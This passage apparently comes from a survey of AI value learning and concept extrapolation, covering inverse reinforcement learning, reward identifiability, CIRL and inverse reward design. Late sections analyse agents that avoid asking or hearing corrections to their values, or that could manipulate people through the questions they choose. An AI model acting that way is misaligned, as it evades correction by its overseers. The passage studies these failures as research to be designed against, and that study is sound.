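ACE was proprietary at the time, so others could not easily check the result, and no independent replication appears to have been published. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, some of them university researchers, have since presented ACE in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025). The paper addresses cases like the cows and camels, where two features always coincide in training and the data don't determine which generalisation is correct.

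### Values in the categories themselves

De Blanc and Armstrong both treat a change of concepts as a change in how the agent describes the world, after which the agent's values must be adapted to the new description. Aronowitz argues that concepts and values are less separate than this in human beings. People usually divide the possibilities into a manageable number of options and outcomes, which she calls a *state space*, instead of considering every possible option. She thinks this division is part of what they value.

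Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat with dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or mild?", and this affects what she eats. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent, because she still holds some of her old values in the way she divides up her choices. On the usual view, Masha has secular values and an outdated way of thinking about food.

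The rival explanation is that a state space merely reflects an agent's values. This is true of some artificial agents, whose engineers derive the representation from the goal. A robot built to trim the hedges in a maze needs to represent their height, whereas one that only has to find the exit needs a floor plan. Human categories also have other sources, such as language, culture and personal history. For example, Gerwien and von Stutterheim found that French speakers watching a video tended to mark a new event when someone changed direction, while German speakers did not, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. Aronowitz also argues that revising every category whenever one's values changed would take a lot of effort and be risky. Since people's current explicit values don't fully explain their categories, and the categories still guide their choices in intelligible ways,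 she concludes that the categories help make up what people value.

If she is right, new concepts can lead to new preferences. Her character Zaid doesn't care about birds, but he spends a lot of time with a brother who does, and gradually starts to sort things by how they affect birds. He might notice, for example, whether a window has a visible coating, which makes birds less likely to fly into it. She thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, because it is better for his values to be coherent. She admits she isn't sure this verdict is intuitive.

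One objection is that people can keep a distinction without valuing anything about it. A former prisoner might still divide her day by the times of roll call, which shows that roll call once mattered to her but not that she misses it. Even in Zaid's case, the distinction between coated and uncoated windows doesn't determine which is better. A person who wanted to keep birds away from his crops could draw the same distinction and prefer the uncoated glass. A state space can therefore influence which outcomes an agent compares, but the agent needs something else to rank them.

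Her argument still creates a problem for translating values into a new model. If Masha adopted a model of lunch with no categories for meat and dairy, a translation that preserved only her explicit utilities would leave out part of what she valued. Whether that would be a loss or an improvement depends on which of her conflicting attitudes she would endorse.

### Choosing among the extensions

An experiment can decide between two hypotheses only if its result would differ between them. In the new CoinRun levels, the agent received no reward for either the coin or the right-hand wall, so trying both would have taught it nothing about which was the goal. It had to get that information from a person or from some further assumption. This answers a commenter on the CoinRun result who argued that any AI capable of science could solve the problem for itself by noticing that it had two hypotheses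 about its goal and running an experiment to decide between them.

Armstrong doesn't want AI systems to depend forever on asking people. He calls this a stopgap for current systems and says it could fail with much more capable ones. If an AI can predict how people will answer each possible question, it can choose its own goal by choosing what to ask. He suggests training it to avoid manipulative questions, but it would then have to extend the concept of manipulation to new cases too.

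Armstrong's longer-term answer is to use more of what people already value. One can first ask why a feature mattered. A landowner who wanted to control the sky because she valued quiet and privacy has good reason to object to a drone outside her window, but little reason to object to an airliner ten kilometres up. One can also consult *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as a wish for them to be consistent or simple. Where several extensions remain, Armstrong would often combine them. He thinks this usually works because people have diminishing returns. Most want some art and some safety, so a mixture is acceptable even if nobody knows the exact exchange rate between the two.

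In the AXRP interview, Filan raises a case in which this fails. Suppose someone has always wanted a high bank balance. Under one extension of his values, he will keep wanting that. Under another, he will want a low balance once the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a length it has never had before. Both fit everything he has done so far. Since they are exact opposites after that point, no compromise is good under both, and giving them equal weight would make him indifferent to money.

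Armstrong replies that a sudden reversal is a more complicated hypothesis, that nothing in the man's behaviour suggests it, and that people would reject it if asked. He also expects odd extensions to cancel out, because for each one that reverses what the man wants, another makes him want the same thing twice as much. With weights of 0.8 for no change, 0.1 for a reversal and 0.1 for a doubling, a balance worth 1 would still be worth 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.9, but this result comes almost entirely from the 0.8 weight on no change. Armstrong compares the difficulty to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. People who can't solve that problem still make good predictions, so the comparison is a reasonable defence of ignoring the blockchain. It is less helpful when two extensions are about equally natural, as with the thermometer reading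 and the feeling of warmth.

Meta-preferences can resolve some of those cases, but they can splinter too. Someone who wants her values to be "consistent" may have to decide whether that means consistent with her past choices or with the principles she now accepts. Armstrong acknowledges that judging whether a concept has extended well depends on values that must also be extended. He doesn't think there is a true essence of human value that would guarantee a single answer. He hopes that many of the available answers are good enough, and cites the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extension. He also says people who started again from the same feelings about fairness might have arrived at a different concept of equality.

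Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI systems might work, doubts that features will be as clear-cut as in Armstrong's formal examples, where each feature is either present or absent and the reward depends on them. He expects a system that learns as the brain does to have features that apply to varying degrees, none of which matches the reward exactly. A plan might fit a desirable concept by 84 percent and an undesirable one by 52 percent. This could happen without any change in the world or the model, so there may be no clear moment when the system should notice that its concepts have broken down.

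Byrnes agrees that such a system should be conservative and ask for advice. For him, conservatism would mean giving more weight to a plan's bad aspects. With equal weights, the plan scores 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32, which is better than doing nothing. Doubling the weight on bad aspects lowers the score to 0.84 − 1.04 = −0.20, which is worse than doing nothing. Even if the system can measure exactly how well the plan fits each concept, a person or an earlier preference may still have to determine how cautious it should be.

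## What inverse reinforcement learning carries over to new situations

People also give information about their values through their actions, without being asked. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from this behaviour, which an AI system can then apply in places where it has never watched anyone. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whose 2000 paper was among the first on IRL, considered the reward function the most compact and transferable description of a task. For example, "find the food" still makes sense after someone rebuilds a house, even though an instruction like "turn right in the hall" no longer works.

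### From behaviour to a reward function

An IRL method starts with a record of the situations a person was in and what she did in each. It also needs a model of how her behaviour depends on reward. The usual choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which a person picks better actions more often but not always:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q_R(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q_R(s, a′)).

Here R is a candidate reward function, and Q_R(s, a) is the total reward it implies for taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, a person with a β of 2 takes the better one 88 percent of the time, and a person with a β of 0 chooses at random.

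The method then compares candidate reward functions by Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × Π_t P(a_t | s_t, R).

A candidate reward function becomes more probable if it makes the observed actions likely. The earliest algorithms had no model of noise in the actions, and looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour scored higher than the alternatives by the widest margin.

To score a state that nobody has visited, many methods describe each state by features φ and treat reward as a weighted sum of them, R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …, so they only have to learn the weights θ. Suppose a woman's behaviour around her house suggests weights of 2 for food, 1 for warmth and −1.5 for noise. A noisy room with food then scores 0.5, and a warm, quiet room without food scores 1. The method predicts that she would prefer the warm room, even if she has never been in either. The prediction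 relies on the same additive assumption as multi-attribute utility theory, so it will be wrong if, for example, she minds noise only when she isn't eating.

### Two doors

Suppose the woman stands in a hall with two doors. The right-hand door leads to food and the left-hand door to an empty room, and she has gone right all ten times. An observer considers three hypotheses: that food is worth 1 to her, that going right is worth 1 to her, and that she doesn't care. With a β of 2, each of her choices has a probability of 0.88 under either of the first two hypotheses and 0.5 under the third. If the observer started with equal probabilities for the three hypotheses, their probabilities after the ten choices are 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002.

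The observer has learned that she isn't indifferent, but not whether she likes food or going right. Watching another thousand trips wouldn't help. If someone now swaps the contents of the rooms, she should prefer the left-hand door if she likes food and the right-hand door if she likes going right. An assistant meant to open the better door for her would have to choose at random.

The difficulty remains with linear features. Food and the right-hand side always occurred together, so her behaviour depends only on the sum of their weights. If the sum is 1, the weights could be 1 for food and 0 for going right, or the reverse, or even 3 and −2. All of these weights give the same rewards in the old house, but they give different values for how much better or worse the left-hand room has become.

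Seeing her go left once after the swap would raise the odds in favour of food to about 7.4 to 1. But the goal was to predict her preference before she showed it. Most people would bet on the food immediately, because they already know that people eat and rarely care which way they turn. That knowledge belongs in the prior, P(R), and doesn't come from the ten trips.

### How a reward can fail to transfer

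Some ambiguity in a reward is harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the woman's preferences as they were. A more troublesome ambiguity comes from *reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. One can give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and change the reward to

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

without changing which behaviour is best. The agent receives a bonus when it enters a state and pays it back when it leaves.

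Shaping can turn one of the door hypotheses into the other. Suppose being in the food room is really worth 1 and everything else 0. Let Φ be 1 for the food room and 0 elsewhere, and set γ to 1 for simplicity. Going through the right-hand door then earns a bonus of 1, and being in the food room earns 1 − 1 = 0. A method that records the bonus as a reward for the action will learn that going right is good and food is worthless, but it will still predict her behaviour in the old house perfectly.

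Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed preventing this by making the learned reward depend only on the state. She is in the same hall whichever door she chooses, so the reward for choosing correctly has to come from the room she ends up in. They proved that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment links its states closely enough, the learned reward matches the true one up to a constant. It then produces the right behaviour no matter how the effects of actions change. They also proved the converse, that a reward that transfers to every such change must depend only on the state.

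Their algorithm, AIRL, trains a classifier to tell the expert's moves from a learner's, while the learner tries to make its moves indistinguishable from the expert's. The classifier contains one function for reward and another for shaping, so the shaping doesn't have to end up in the reward. In a small test with 16 states, the version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward. A version whose reward could also depend on actions did only slightly better than random behaviour once the researchers changed where the actions led.

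They also used AIRL to learn a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards. They then shrank and disabled the robot's two front legs. A robot with this altered body, trained on the learned reward, turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs. Copying the original robot's behaviour scored −58.8, and training on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward was useful but far from a full substitute for the true one.

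Restricting the reward to states lowered AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892 on another simulated robot, where nothing changed between training and testing. A state-only reward also can't express some ordinary preferences, such as preferring to buy an apple rather than steal one, unless the description of the state records how the person got the apple.

Rewards are also ambiguous when an action's result depends on chance. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers changes to a reward that move value between an action's possible results while keeping the average the same. Suppose a commuter's bus is on time 80 percent of the time. Being on time is worth 1 to her and being late 0, so the bus is worth 0.8, and she takes it instead of walking, which is worth 0.7. An observer could also conclude that being on time is worth 0.5 and being late is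 worth 2, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 is also 0.8. If the service gets worse and the bus is on time only 20 percent of the time, its true value falls to 0.2 and she should walk, but the observer's reward values the bus at 1.7. The paper proves that if the data can't distinguish between such rewards, they also can't determine what is optimal after any change in the probabilities.

### Learning from more than one environment

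An observer could also watch people with the same reward in different environments. If one woman goes right to reach food and another, in a house with the rooms swapped, goes left to reach it, a shared liking for going right can't explain both choices. Earlier researchers had worked out when two experts are enough. It depends on the *rank* (the number of independent rows or columns) of a matrix that combines the two environments. This result assumes that the observer knows exactly how each expert behaves.

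Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the rank condition isn't enough when the observer has only a limited number of demonstrations. Their example has a good state and a bad one, and two experts acting in different environments. The first expert lands in the bad state 75 percent of the time, whatever it does. The second lands there 25 percent of the time, except that one action in the bad state changes the probability slightly. The two environments satisfy the rank condition, but the experts have so little control over where they go that an observer learns almost nothing about the reward from their choices. A reward that swaps good and bad fits both experts nearly perfectly. In a third environment, where an agent in the good state can choose to stay, an agent with the swapped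 reward tends to leave.

They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the environments are. If two experts' environments differ enough, and the learned reward explains both experts' behavior accurately enough, the reward will work well under any change in where actions lead. With one expert, they can guarantee this only for small changes.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are more optimistic about learning from one expert. Other researchers had found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly in some settings and blamed its assumptions. Zhang and colleagues give a rank condition for a state-only reward to transfer and argue that large environments almost always meet it. They attribute the failures to unstable training, and report much better transfer when they use one training algorithm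 to learn the reward and another to apply it.

Their argument that the condition usually holds assumes a random environment in which every pattern of movement between states is equally likely. In a house like that, almost every room would lead to almost every other. The two-door house fails the condition if the woman stays in whichever room she enters, because the matrix then has rank 1 and the condition requires rank 2. Real environments have walls, locked doors and choices that people can't undo, so the condition may fail more often than the random model suggests.

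All of these theorems also keep the set of states fixed. They cover changed circumstances, such as a familiar room behind a different door, but not a kind of room the observer has never seen. The reward for a new state has to come from its features or from some other claim about what it resembles.

### Preferences or mistakes

Even unlimited observation in every possible environment wouldn't be enough to determine what a person wants if the observer didn't know how well the person plans. The woman who follows the food from room to room might like food and be good at getting it, or she might hate food and reliably choose what is worst for her.

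*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always produce π.

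One would normally dismiss such planners as contrived and prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
- She is perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly what she does at every moment.
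- She is perfectly irrational, and wants to avoid doing what she does at every moment.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation must contain. Simplicity also doesn't separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. If a program describes a woman who likes food and plans fairly well, a few extra symbols are enough to reverse both the reward and the planner without changing the behaviour.

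These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that "reasonable" has no settled definition. They also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their argument that the reversed explanation isn't ruled out doesn't depend on the sensible one being more complex.

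A user called Veedrac objected that the theorem concerns mathematical functions, and people are physical systems. A temperature scale can rise or fall as things get hotter, and neither version is much simpler, but some things are still objectively hotter than others. Similarly, a preference for a happy life over one of agony could be a fact about a person even if a simplicity rule can't determine which way round to write it. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong replies that preferences are an interpretation people place on one another. People find this interpretation natural because evolution gave them similar machinery for empathy. An AI system without that machinery could predict everything people do and still conclude that they are fully rational.

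Veedrac has a point about the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour, whereas a scientist could look inside a brain and find a process that represents food as desirable and then searches for ways to get it. But she would still need a reason to read a pattern of activity as liking instead of disliking. The researchers who watched rats lick their lips after tasting salt took this as a sign of pleasure, which is a very reasonable assumption, but the licking alone doesn't establish it. So an observer has to add assumptions to the evidence, whether or not preferences are objective. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and think a few simple ones might be enough.

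### What people assume about one another

People agree quite well about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp studied such assumptions in *People Learn Other People's Preferences through Inverse Decision-Making* (2017). In one experiment, participants ranked 47 of other people's choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for a particular item. A model that worked backwards from choices to preferences, much as IRL does, predicted their rankings well. A later experiment found that participants didn't expect others to choose perfectly.

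The Boltzmann formula shows why the rejected options matter in such judgements. Suppose an observer wonders whether a person values a pear at 2 or at 0, when other fruit is worth 0 and β is 1. If the person picks the pear over one other fruit, the odds of the higher value over the lower are multiplied by 1.8, compared with 2.8 if the person picks it over three others.

These findings suggest that people assume something like noisy rationality, which would rule out the case of the woman who hates food and always fails to avoid it. They don't show that the assumption is true. They also cover only items among the options shown, so they don't tell us how people judge someone's attitude to things she has never had the chance to choose.

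### Watching someone who is still learning

Boltzmann rationality describes someone who already has her values but makes random errors when acting on them. But many people are still finding out what they like. Someone new to cinema, for example, might try several genres before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person. The learner receives rewards, but the observer sees only her actions and has to estimate the rewards while she is still learning.

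They first assume only that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning her average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then discover her best option by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. In the simplest setting, where she faces the same choice each time, the observer's total loss from following these guesses exceeds hers by at most 1.

But the observer can't learn how she values anything else. Suppose she watches a thriller every night. She might like all genres equally, or she might like thrillers and get nothing from the rest, and both fit the no-regret assumption. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any method of estimating a learner's rewards will, for some learner of this kind, make errors that don't shrink with time. If thrillers became unavailable, the observer wouldn't know what to offer her.

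A less decisive learner reveals more. They next assume that she chooses by the Boltzmann rule and that her own estimates of the rewards approach the truth. The observer can now work backwards from how often she picks each option. Suppose she has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 westerns, and β is 1. The observer takes the logarithm of each share and subtracts the average of the three logarithms:

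| Genre | Share of films | Logarithm of share | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrillers | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.83 |
| Comedies | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.14 |
| Westerns | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.96 |

Only the differences between the estimates matter. The observer can rank the estimates without knowing β, but would need it to get the size of the differences right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of such estimates shrinks over time if she learns fast enough. They conjecture, but do not prove, that an observer can also match her whole pattern of choices at a similar rate.

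The guarantee applies only after she has tried every option at least once. If she has never watched a documentary, documentaries have a share of zero, and zero has no logarithm. The guarantee is also weakest for the options she seldom picks, because a small error in a small share changes its logarithm a lot. The learner's mistakes and experiments therefore help the observer rank her second and third choices, but not the films that neither of them has any experience of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real people aren't exactly Boltzmann learners, and that one may want rewards that remain useful in a different environment, which their results don't provide.

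### Extending a reward to unseen objects

A robot can learn to pack a paintbrush into a bag without learning what to do with modelling clay. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem with a language model, GPT-4o. The robot first learns a linear reward from a person's demonstrations, with features such as the distance between its gripper and an object. GPT-4o then compares the demonstrations with movements the person didn't prefer, such as the shortest path, and describes what the person seems to want, for example to "pack art supplies".

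When the robot meets a new object, the language model classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to that intent. If the object is relevant, the robot treats it as the training object that plays the same role, and otherwise as a distraction. The robot therefore scores the clay as if it were a paintbrush, without changing the learned reward. If the inferred intent had been to set aside painting supplies, the robot would have treated the clay as a distraction.

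Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with over 50 unseen objects. The robot had to place a mug without carrying liquid near electronics, sweep paper away from a spill, pack a backpack or put things in a drawer. They measured how often the reward was higher for the movement the person would prefer, using 250 pairs of movements per scene and three random seeds. They compared GIFT with matching objects by appearance, matching them by the wording of their descriptions, and asking the language model for a match without telling it the intent.

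GIFT did best on all four tasks, improving on the next best method by 20 percent for the backpack and the drawer and by 7 percent for the mug and the spill. Among the other methods, comparing objects by description wrongly made a toothbrush seem similar to a paintbrush, and comparing them by appearance made a broomstick seem similar to one. The language model without an intent often missed relevant objects. On a physical robot arm, GIFT also favoured packing the clay and storing a phone among the valuables.

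These results are encouraging, but the simulated preferences came from intents the researchers chose, such as packing reading material or storing electronics. A language model is likely to recognise such ordinary aims. It would probably do worse with someone who packed the paintbrush because her sister had given it to her. Amin and colleagues say that the model may describe an intent too broadly or too narrowly, that it can't yet decline to answer when it is unsure, and that they gave it clean labels for the objects instead of raw images.

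The method also gives many novel outcomes the same score. If the robot treats both clay and an easel as paintbrushes, packing either one in the same way scores the same, however much the person prefers one to the other. Amin and colleagues offer a proof that matching can't distort the reward much, as long as the reward varies smoothly with similarity under the intent. In the version they tested, similarity is either 0 or 1, so the proof assumes that a matched object is worth exactly as much as the object it replaces, which is what one would most like to check.

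### Rewards, values and reasons

De Font-Reaulx objects more generally that IRL confuses reward with value. He thinks an IRL system that observes Miriam getting a flu shot might naturally infer that being vaccinated is rewarding to her in itself. A system that makes this mistake can't infer that she would also welcome other ways of avoiding flu. He concludes that IRL recovers people's preferences, not the rewards those preferences came from.

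This is too strong as a description of IRL in general. The Q in the Boltzmann formula already includes later consequences, so a system with flu in its model can explain the shot by a dislike of flu. The difficulty, as with the two doors, is that the system can also explain the shot in other ways. On the earlier figures, the shot is worth 4 to Miriam if flu is worth −100. It is also worth 4 if she doesn't mind flu and being vaccinated is worth 6 in itself, less 2 for the sore arm.

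An observer could tell the hypotheses apart by watching what Miriam does when the facts change. If the shot stopped affecting her risk, it would be worth −2 to her under the first hypothesis and still 4 under the second. If she then declined it, her choice would support the first hypothesis about her reasons, and the observer could use that to predict her attitude to masks or a new antiviral drug.

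AIRL directly tests the objection because it has separate functions for reward and value. When Fu and colleagues let the reward function depend on actions, it included information about long-term value and failed when the environment changed. This is the confusion de Font-Reaulx describes. When they restricted the reward function to states, the algorithm recovered the true reward in their small test, and in suitable environments the value function provably recovers the true value. So IRL can separate reward from value, but only with an assumption about what rewards depend on.

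His objection is more persuasive about beliefs. Many IRL methods assume that people know how the world works. A system that assumes the misinformed smoker knows the true risk of 0.1 will conclude that he values the disease at −50 or higher, since otherwise the 5 he gets from smoking wouldn't be worth the risk. He actually values it at −200, so the system would badly underestimate how much he would welcome a cure.

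Some researchers have tried to infer beliefs as well. Reddy, Dragan and Levine's *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) infers what people believe about the effects of their actions, and Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman developed a method for learning the preferences of agents who are ignorant or inconsistent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite such work as evidence that modelling people's errors can improve estimates of their rewards. But inferring beliefs adds another unknown. The smoker may dread the disease but believe smoking is safe, or he may know the risk and not care much. An observer who sees only the smoking can't tell which is true, though asking the smoker about the risk might reveal it.

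De Font-Reaulx proposes to fix this by building a model of the person's beliefs about causes into IRL. With this change alone, the system still couldn't determine which of Miriam's values are basic, for the same reason that it couldn't determine this from ten trips through the right-hand door.

### The observer and the agent

IRL usually assumes that the person already has a reward function covering every state the observer may ask about. An agent choosing between a night on a sleeper train and an ocean cruise may not have such a function yet, although it knows which ticket it meant to buy and the observer does not.

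The agent can also draw on its senses and the state of its body, though it has to trust them. An observer who had watched Robinson and Berridge's rats avoid the salt lever would have inferred a strongly negative reward for salt. The rats could sense from their bodies when that reward had changed, but an observer could have predicted the change only by knowing something about what salt does for a rat.

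## Value learning under uncertainty about the objective

After watching the woman in the hall go through the right-hand door ten times, an observer still has two plausible hypotheses about what she wants. Several designs for a system meant to help her keep both hypotheses, assign each a probability, and use both to choose an action, rather than treating one as a fixed objective. Such a system can represent its uncertainty about a novel outcome, but it still needs a rule for deciding how to act under that uncertainty.

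### A weighted pool of utility functions

Daniel Dewey proposed an early design of this kind in 2011. LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning* quotes the central passage, in which an agent has "a pool of possible utility functions" instead of just one. The probability of each function depends on the agent's interaction history, meaning everything it has done and observed. The agent then chooses the action a with the highest value of

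Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h),

where h is a possible future history and U is a utility function in the pool.

*Value learners & wireheading* explains the rule with a drone that can take someone's sandwich to her home or her workplace. Suppose the drone thinks there is a 60 percent chance she wants the sandwich at home, and that delivery is worth 1 in the right place and 0 in the wrong one. Flying straight to her home has an expected value of 0.6. Calling her first lowers the value of the delivery by 0.1, but the drone will then know where to go, so the expected value is 0.9. The drone therefore has a reason to ask, although nobody gave it a rule about asking.

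Suppose she might be on a boat, and nothing in the drone's history bears on whether she would want a sandwich there. The drone can still calculate the delivery's expected value. If functions with half of the probability assign the delivery a value of 1 and the rest assign it −1, the estimate is 0. That estimate comes entirely from the functions the designers put in the pool and the initial probabilities they chose. The designers also have to specify P(U | h), which determines what counts as evidence about her values.

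### An agent that would rather not ask

The drone calls because the formula evaluates each future by the probabilities the drone would have in that future. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows what happens if an agent uses its present probabilities instead. In his example, from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, an agent thinks baking cakes and causing deaths are equally likely to be good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. It will believe the answer.

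If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake or causing three deaths. By its present values, these are worth 0.5 and 1.5, or 1 on average, which is less than 1.5, so it doesn't ask. By the values it would have after each answer, they are worth 1 and 3, or 2 on average, so it should ask. Armstrong warns that designers could easily make the mistake of using the agent's present values without realising it.

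Judging actions by the agent's later values doesn't always help. Suppose the agent has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth 1, because it will bake one cake and value only cakes. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities for valuing cakes and valuing deaths stay at one half each, so causing three deaths is still worth 1.5, and it avoids the question. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have chosen to ask, even though the answer would be the same.

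The fault is that the agent knows what it will learn but hasn't changed its probabilities accordingly. "Conservation of expected ethics", discussed earlier in connection with wireheading, rules this out by forbidding any action that changes the expected probability of a hypothesis. But Armstrong shows that this condition is too weak. Suppose cake and death are equally likely to be the right thing to produce, and the agent can make three of whichever is easier or one of the other. It will find out which is easier before it acts, so it expects a utility of 1.5. If a reliable person is about to tell it that the harder option is right, it expects only 1, so it would prefer not to hear this. The agent still meets the condition, because cake and death remain equally likely to be right. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as "cakes are easy to make". He isn't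 sure how to build an agent that meets this stronger requirement.

As an alternative, he also proposes compensating the agent for changing its values. If it expects 1.5 from its old utility function and 1 from its new one, it receives an extra 0.5 when it switches, so it has no reason to prevent or encourage the change. However, such an agent may have no motive to protect the system through which it learns. It would also give up anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

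*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that an agent that can influence what it learns may choose a plan that is worse than another under every reward function it is considering. For example, suppose the first plan earns 10 under reward function A and 2 under B, and leads the agent to conclude that B is correct. The second plan earns 9 under A and 1 under B, and leads the agent to conclude that A is correct. An agent that maximises the reward it will eventually believe in scores the first plan at 2 and the second at 9, so it chooses the second, even though that plan earns less under both functions.

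*Learning the Value of Value Learning* gives a more optimistic account of agents that treat their utility functions as provisional. Its guarantee for value learning parallels the standard result that free factual information never has negative expected value to a rational agent. The guarantee doesn't cover Armstrong's second agent, because that agent expects to value cakes more in the future but hasn't yet raised its current valuation.

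### Demonstrations meant to teach

Dewey's agent uses people as a source of evidence, but people can also try to make that evidence useful. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only she knows the parameter θ that determines it. The robot starts with a prior over θ and learns from what she does. If it learns that she wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for her rather than wanting coffee for itself.

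In one example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so under ordinary IRL, she would make two staples. But a robot that saw this would estimate θ at 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 afterwards. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

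Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested simulated teachers on a navigation task, using 500 randomly chosen rewards. A teacher who only maximised reward went to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teacher who chose an instructive route visited other good areas too, and the robot did better afterwards. Robots learned most when they expected the teacher to be somewhat unreliable. A robot that expected perfect behaviour couldn't distinguish between the many rewards for which the same route was best.

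The person can only teach the robot about outcomes she can demonstrate. Once the robot works alone, its best policy is to maximise reward according to its average estimate of θ. In the navigation task, the prior on each feature's weight was uniform between −1 and 1. If a demonstration gives no evidence about a feature, the feature's average weight stays at 0, so the robot neither seeks nor avoids it. Dewey's agent would do the same with the same prior. The person could prevent this only by foreseeing that the feature would matter and finding a way to show the robot how she values it. She would also have to know how she values it, and the game assumes that she knows θ from the start.

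*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) greatly reduces the computation needed to solve these games and relaxes the assumption that the person is rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the person still teaches and the robot still benefits from interpreting her actions as teaching. But the robot still depends on its prior for anything her actions don't reveal.

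### A stated reward as evidence

Designers often write down a reward function instead of demonstrating what they want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, building a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and for staying off the grass. She doesn't think about lava, and her terrain detector wasn't trained on it, so the detector gives lava an arbitrary score. A robot that acts on this score may drive into the lava.

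Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the stated reward as an observation about what Alice wants. They assume that she was likely to choose a reward function if it led to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃).

Here φ̃ lists how much of each feature the robot would typically encounter in Alice's environment if it followed the stated reward, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Since her environment contains no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is 0 whichever reward she states, so her choice is equally likely whether she hates lava, likes it or doesn't care. The robot therefore keeps its prior probabilities for the value of lava, even if Alice's function gives lava a definite score.

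Suppose the value of crossing the lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and crossing saves the robot 2 compared with going round. The possible results are:

| Value of crossing lava | Total if the robot crosses | Total if it goes round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| +10 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 0 |
| Worst case | −8 | 0 |

A planner that maximises expected value crosses the lava, because crossing has an expected value of +2 and going round is worth 0. It would do the same if it were certain that lava was worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning by expected value always amounts to planning with the average reward function, so the robot's uncertainty makes no difference. A planner that maximises the worst case goes round, because the worst case is −8 for crossing and 0 for going round.

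The uncertainty would also matter if the robot could ask Alice. It would go around the lava if she disliked it and cross otherwise, for an average reward of (0 + 2 + 12)/3, or about 4.7. Even an expected-value planner should therefore ask her if doing so lowers its reward by less than 2.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be important.

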